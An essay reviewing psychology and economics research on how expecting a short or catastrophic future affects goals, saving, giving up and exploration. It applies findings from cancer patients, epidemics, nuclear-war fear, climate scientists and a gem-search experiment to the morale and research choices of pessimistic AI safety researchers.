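Nobody seems to have followed pessimistic AI safety researchers over time or run an experiment on them. But psychologists and economists have studied cancer patients, people living through epidemics and Americans who feared nuclear war, and a newspaper has surveyed climate scientists who expect their warnings to fail. These studies can indicate whether expecting a short or grim future tends to change what people do. The main difficulty in applying them to AI safety is that many subjects feared their own deaths, not everyone's.

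### What people want when time is short

Laura Carstensen, a psychologist at Stanford University, developed socioemotional selectivity theory to explain why older people report greater emotional well-being than younger people despite the hardships of age. According to the theory, people who expect a long future explore by learning things and meeting strangers, partly because this may be useful later. People who expect a short future care more about what is emotionally rewarding now, such as time with their families. In the theory, this difference comes from how much time people think they have left, whatever their age.

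In the standard test, people imagine having half an hour free and choose whom to spend it with: a close relative, a new acquaintance they seem to have much in common with, or the author of a book they have read. Younger adults usually spread their choices fairly evenly, while older adults favor the relative. When younger adults imagine having little time left, they choose much as older adults do. Helene Fung and Carstensen found the same shift during the 2003 SARS epidemic in Hong Kong. Younger adults chose the relative as often as older adults did at the height of the epidemic, and the usual gap reappeared after the epidemic's peak had passed.

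*COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation* (2023) repeated the test on 1,848 Americans in four separate samples. The first two surveys took place as the pandemic first peaked, and the other two after vaccines became available. The percentages who chose the relative were as follows.

| Survey | Aged 18 to 35 | Aged 36 to 59 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 66% | 71% | 77% |
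| May 2020 | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| March 2021 | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021 | 51% | 63% | 71% |

The pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that fear of death caused it. The 11-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups in April 2020 wasn't statistically significant, though with only 254 people, a real gap of that size could fail to reach significance. The surveys didn't measure how much time people thought they had left. The relative was also someone participants hadn't seen recently, and they may simply have missed their families during lockdown.

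A randomized experiment gives less support for applying the theory to young people. *Contrasting the Effects of Mortality Salience and Future Time Limitation* (2020) assigned 438 people to six conditions, which prompted them to think about limited time, death in different ways, both, or neither. The participants then divided resources among other people. Older adults who thought about limited time and reflected on death gave more to people who were close to them and shared their view of the world. Younger adults showed no such change, and most of the alignment researchers who answered AE Studio's 2024 survey were under 30. Perhaps a brief prompt is too weak to affect young people the way a real epidemic can.

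Studying people who are seriously ill is a stronger test. *Living With Limited Time* (Sullivan-Singh, Stanton and Low, 2015) compared 113 women who had metastatic breast cancer with 50 who had never had cancer. Each woman listed her goals in everyday life, and two raters coded them. On average, 78% of the patients' goals involved enjoying the present, compared with 61% in the other group. Planning for the future was part of 32% of the patients' goals and 42% of the other group's. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many goals involved learning or spending time with people close to them.

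The raters knew which women had cancer, and this could have influenced their coding. Illness can also rule out plans that a healthy person with the same life expectancy could still make. The patients listed fewer goals, about 6.5 each compared with 8.9, but tiredness might explain this just as well as a short future does.

This research is most relevant to hedonic retreat, but people who focus on the present don't always seek pleasure. Sullivan-Singh and colleagues give "be a good role model for others" as an example of a goal typical of people with limited time. Fung and Fung (2024), in *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood*, reviewed studies published since 1992 and found that researchers had used "emotionally meaningful" in several senses. The most common was a preference for positive things over negative ones, and another was closeness to other people. An AI safety researcher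 who finds her colleagues and her work more meaningful than anything else could therefore keep working, and this would be fully consistent with the theory.

It is also unclear whether people feel better after such a shift. The cancer patients with more present-focused goals had fewer intrusive thoughts about their illness three months later. But younger adults who chose the relative at the height of the SARS epidemic recovered less from their distress than those who chose someone else. Chu and Carstensen (2022) acknowledge in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory* that several studies found no emotional benefit from a sense of limited time, and that in some cases it predicted poorer well-being. This is at least consistent with Mowshowitz's view that living for pleasure soon feels empty.

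Exhaustion can lead to the same choices as expecting a short future. In one small experiment, mentally tired younger adults preferred close companions to knowledgeable ones regardless of how much time they imagined having. A burned-out researcher who spends all her free time with her family may therefore seem to be responding to her forecast when she is mostly tired.

The largest obstacle to applying these studies to safety researchers is that all these people faced their own deaths rather than everyone's. A woman with metastatic cancer can't cure herself by working harder, but whatever she does for her daughter may outlast her. A safety researcher's work might make the catastrophe less likely, but if it comes, little that she has done for anyone will survive it. She therefore has a reason to keep working that the patient doesn't have, but she lacks one of the patient's main reasons for caring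 about the future. Choosing a companion for half an hour is also a much smaller decision than resigning.

### Saving under the threat of war and early death

Nuclear war is a closer match because it threatens everyone at once. In a Gallup poll at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. By 1989, the figure had fallen to 29%. A world war needn't kill everybody, so these answers aren't equivalent to a P(doom) of 50%. Still, about half of American adults expressed a belief nearly as grim as those of the most pessimistic safety leaders, and most of them kept going to work, though very few had jobs meant to prevent the war.

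The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that fear of nuclear war reduced saving, because a greater threat shortens the future people plan for and makes them less willing to put off spending. Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, found a large and statistically significant effect on private saving in the United States, but did not regard his tests as conclusive. For the version he published four years later, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, he added the perceived threat to a standard equation for predicting saving. One of his measures of that threat was the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets to show how close it thinks the world is to disaster.

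His caution was justified because the clock had only about a dozen settings between 1947 and 1984, and inflation, taxes and public pensions all changed in the same years. Slemrod's *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) compared countries and again linked greater fear to lower saving, but countries also differ in how much their citizens need to save.

Data on individuals avoid some of these problems. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings, and they planned to save less. The relationship held after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

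This is the best evidence that fear of a collective catastrophe goes with lower saving, as some pessimists in AI safety say it does for them. But each survey recorded people's fears and finances at only one time, so it can't show which changed first. Someone who had just lost her savings might have become gloomier about the world. The surveys also relied on what people said about their money rather than on bank records.

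Fear of an early personal death seems to work in a similar way. In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that young people underestimate their chances of survival, while old people overestimate theirs. In an earlier version, they give the example of a 28-year-old man who puts his risk of dying within five years at 7.2%, when it is really 0.6%. When they put beliefs like his into a standard model of how people save and spend over their lives, the young save 26% less than they would if they knew the true probabilities, and retirees spend their savings 27% more slowly.

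The 26% is a model's estimate, not a measured change in behavior. But the model fits spending data much better with the mistaken beliefs than with the true probabilities, and in the survey, people's beliefs about survival correlated with how much they saved. The example also makes the researchers' savings decisions look less eccentric. If a young man saves less because he overestimates his risk of dying by 33, someone who gives humanity an even chance of surviving the decade should save less still.

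Safety researchers differ from these young people in two ways that could matter. First, they have usually thought about their forecasts for a long time, whereas Heimer and colleagues attribute the young people's mistakes to giving too much weight to the most salient causes of death. A considered estimate of 50% might affect a researcher's spending more than a vague dread would, or it might affect it less if she treats the estimate as an intellectual position and lives as before. Second, a catastrophe would also kill the researchers' heirs. A father who expects to die young may save more to provide for his children, but he loses that reason to save if he expects them to die with him.

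Economists usually assume that people who expect shorter lives are less patient, but Sunde, Falk and Hermle (2026) point out that this assumption has lacked empirical support. In an earlier version of their work, they used data on the patience of 80,000 people in 76 countries to compare groups of the same age and sex whose life expectancies differed. Ten more years of life expectancy was associated with a discount factor (the value a person places today on a dollar received later) 5 percentage points higher.

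Suppose a researcher who expected to live another 50 years now expects only 20. If the result extends linearly, her discount factor would fall by 15 points, perhaps from 0.90 to 0.75. A delayed reward would lose about a sixth of its value to her, which might make a long research project less appealing. But people in countries with short life expectancies have expected shorter lives since childhood, and nobody knows whether reading an alarming forecast changes someone's patience in the same way.

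None of these saving studies says anything about how hard people worked, so they bear on hedonic retreat only indirectly.

### Letting go of a goal and finding another

In *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (2003), Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues distinguished the ability to let go of a goal one can't reach (goal disengagement) from the ability to find new goals and put effort into them (goal reengagement). They asked 115 undergraduates how easily they did each, compared 120 younger and older adults, and studied 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. Both abilities were sometimes associated with greater well-being.

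In a later meta-analysis of 31 samples, quality of life correlated more strongly with the ability to take up new goals (0.19) than with the ability to disengage from old ones (0.08). Both correlations are small, corresponding to about 3.6% and 0.6% of the variation in quality of life between people.

People who let go of goals easily had somewhat less distress and other negative feelings (a correlation of −0.12), but hardly any more positive ones (0.02, which could easily be chance). People who readily took up new goals had more positive feelings (0.24). If this applies to AI safety, a researcher who quits because the work seems hopeless may feel some relief, but she is unlikely to become happy unless she finds something else worth doing.

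The causation could run the other way, though. Haase and colleagues (2021) followed people over time and found that greater well-being predicted later improvement in taking up new goals, but not in letting go of old ones. So if a researcher leaves in good spirits and is soon absorbed in a new cause, her good spirits may explain her enthusiasm for it.

These findings bear on disengagement from AI safety, though the word has a broader meaning in that field. In the psychologists' questionnaires, the goal is unattainable by assumption. A parent can't undo a child's diagnosis, and a student who has failed an entrance exam for the last time can't take it again. But pessimists and their colleagues disagree about whether anyone can still prevent an AI catastrophe. The studies also measure whether giving up is good for the person who does it, but giving up could still harm everyone else if she was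 one of the few people who might have helped.

A new goal also doesn't show that a researcher made a reasoned choice. Someone who leaves alignment research to work on pandemic prevention and someone who leaves to surf every beach in Portugal have both taken up new goals, and both might score highly on reengagement. In *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025) describe the research on adjusting goals as fragmented across theories and areas of life. This is another reason not to expect results about students and parents to apply neatly to a small profession.

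### Climate scientists who expect failure

Climate scientists are a better comparison in one respect, because they are experts on the danger they fear. Carrington (2024), a journalist at the Guardian, tried to contact every senior author of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change since 2018. He found contact details for 843 scientists, and 383 replied, according to Common Dreams.

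Of those who replied, 77% expected the world to warm by at least 2.5°C above preindustrial levels this century, and almost half expected at least 3°C. Only 6% thought warming would stay within the internationally agreed limit of 1.5°C. According to The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024), many foresaw famines, mass migration and conflict, and one, Gretta Pecl, expected major disruption to society within five years.

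Ruth Cerezo-Mota told Carrington that it was sometimes almost impossible not to feel "hopeless and broken," and Carrington was struck by how many other scientists used similar words. But The Guardian's *'Hopeless and broken'* summed them up as "terrified, but determined to keep fighting," and reported their warning that people must not give up. An expert can therefore feel hopeless and still keep working.

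Carrington's sample is better than one recruited through an open invitation on a forum, because he began with a fixed list and almost half the people on it answered. Still, the share of the whole list that expected 2.5°C could be anywhere from 35%, if none of those who didn't reply shared that forecast, to 90%, if all of them did. Scientists who had given up and stopped caring about climate change had little reason to answer a journalist's questions about it, so the survey probably missed some of them.

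The main figures are also counts of forecasts. The evidence of the scientists' determination to keep fighting is their own statements, and a reporter chose whom to quote. A better test would compare how much the most pessimistic respondents and the rest published over several years, and whether they volunteered for the panel's next report.

Even if every climate scientist who had lost hope kept working, AI safety researchers might not, because climate damage comes in degrees. Climate scientists who expect the world to miss a target can nearly always hope to limit the damage, which makes carrying on easier to justify. A scientist who is certain that the world will miss 1.5°C can still help keep warming to 2.5°C instead of 3°C, and millions of people would be better off. For someone who fears that AI will kill everyone, narrowly failing to prevent it would be no better than failing badly.

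### Easy problems without despair

The remaining experiment involves no frightening forecast. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing about one fairly good option stops people from looking for a better one. The experiment is relevant to comfortable work and suggests that a group can settle for a second-best option even if nobody in it is pessimistic.

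They recruited 180people, mainly students, through a laboratory in Vienna. In each round, five players faced five mountains, each of which hid one kind of gem. A mountain had a 60% chance of hiding topazes, which were worth little, a 20% chance of hiding rubies and a 20% chance of hiding diamonds. The players took turns to pick a mountain. The game then revealed the gems in the mountains they had picked, and they all chose again. Players who chose the same mountain each received its full value. In some rounds, the players learned at the start what one mountain contained.

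In one of the experiment's sets of values, a topaz is worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. An unknown mountain is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 11 = 4 on average. If the players already know where the rubies are, someone who explores instead gives up an average of 2 in the first period. She has a 20% chance of finding diamonds, which would earn her an extra 5 in the second period, so she gains only 1 on average. A player who cares only about her own earnings should take the ruby. But all five players could move to the diamonds if she found them, so the group would gain 5 on average for the 2 she gave up. Each player would like somebody else to explore, so nobody will explore if they all act on that preference.

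The players behaved much as this calculation predicts. Over 720 rounds, revealing a ruby cut the share of unknown mountains that a group explored by 38.6 percentage points, compared with rounds that started with no information. It also made groups 56% less likely to find a diamond when there was one, and lowered their total earnings by about 5%. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect, so the harm came from information about an option good enough to be tempting.

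Competition weakened the effect of revealing a ruby. When players earned nothing from a mountain that more than three of them had chosen, revealing a ruby still reduced exploration by about 20 points but no longer lowered earnings. When only one player could profit from each mountain, the effect disappeared.

The game lasted less than an hour and paid about €15 on average, so it is weak evidence about careers. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore also studied records of real scientists' research into the genetic causes of thousands of diseases between 1980 and 2019. If researchers had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, they were 16 percentage points less likely to make a major breakthrough afterward than if all the early candidates had looked weak. Finding a moderately promising gene delayed the breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years.

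One of their examples is Tangier disease, which leaves people with very little "good" cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link to one gene, and researchers concentrated on it for years, not identifying the gene that actually causes the disease until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, the first leads were weak, so researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

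Diseases with promising early leads may differ from others in ways that also affect later discoveries. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that scientists can study a human gene more cheaply if mice have it too. Which genes scientists studied first therefore depended partly on an accident of biology, and the result held when the analysis relied on it. The gene research is therefore the strongest evidence here about what experts do rather than what they say.

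It also adds a cause of streetlighting to those John Wentworth proposed, selection and flinching. The rewards of exploring go mostly to other people, so an alignment researcher could see the hard problem clearly, feel no urge to look away, and still work on a method that gives fairly good results on current models, hoping that someone else will take the risk. If many of her colleagues do the same, critics may wrongly accuse them of cowardice or despair.

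But a ruby is worth more than half as much as a diamond, while comfortable work, by definition, doesn't address the main risk. The game resembles AI safety only if the easy research is worth something to humanity, or if the rubies stand for the researcher's own rewards, such as publications and a secure job. The players also knew exactly what each gem was worth and how common it was, whereas people in alignment disagree about which research directions have any value.

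The experiment didn't vary how likely the players were to have a future, but this could change whether they should explore. Suppose the second period takes place only with probability q. The first player to explore still gives up 2, but the expected gain to the group falls from 5 to 5q, so exploring is worth it for the group only if q is above 40%. Below that, everyone should take the rubies, even if they care only about the group. Researchers who move to quicker, more certain projects when their timelines shorten may be making this calculation, and their choice is sound if those projects reduce the risk. An experimenter could tell some groups that q is 90% and others that it is 30%, and see whether players stop exploring only when it no longer benefits the group on average, or well before that point.
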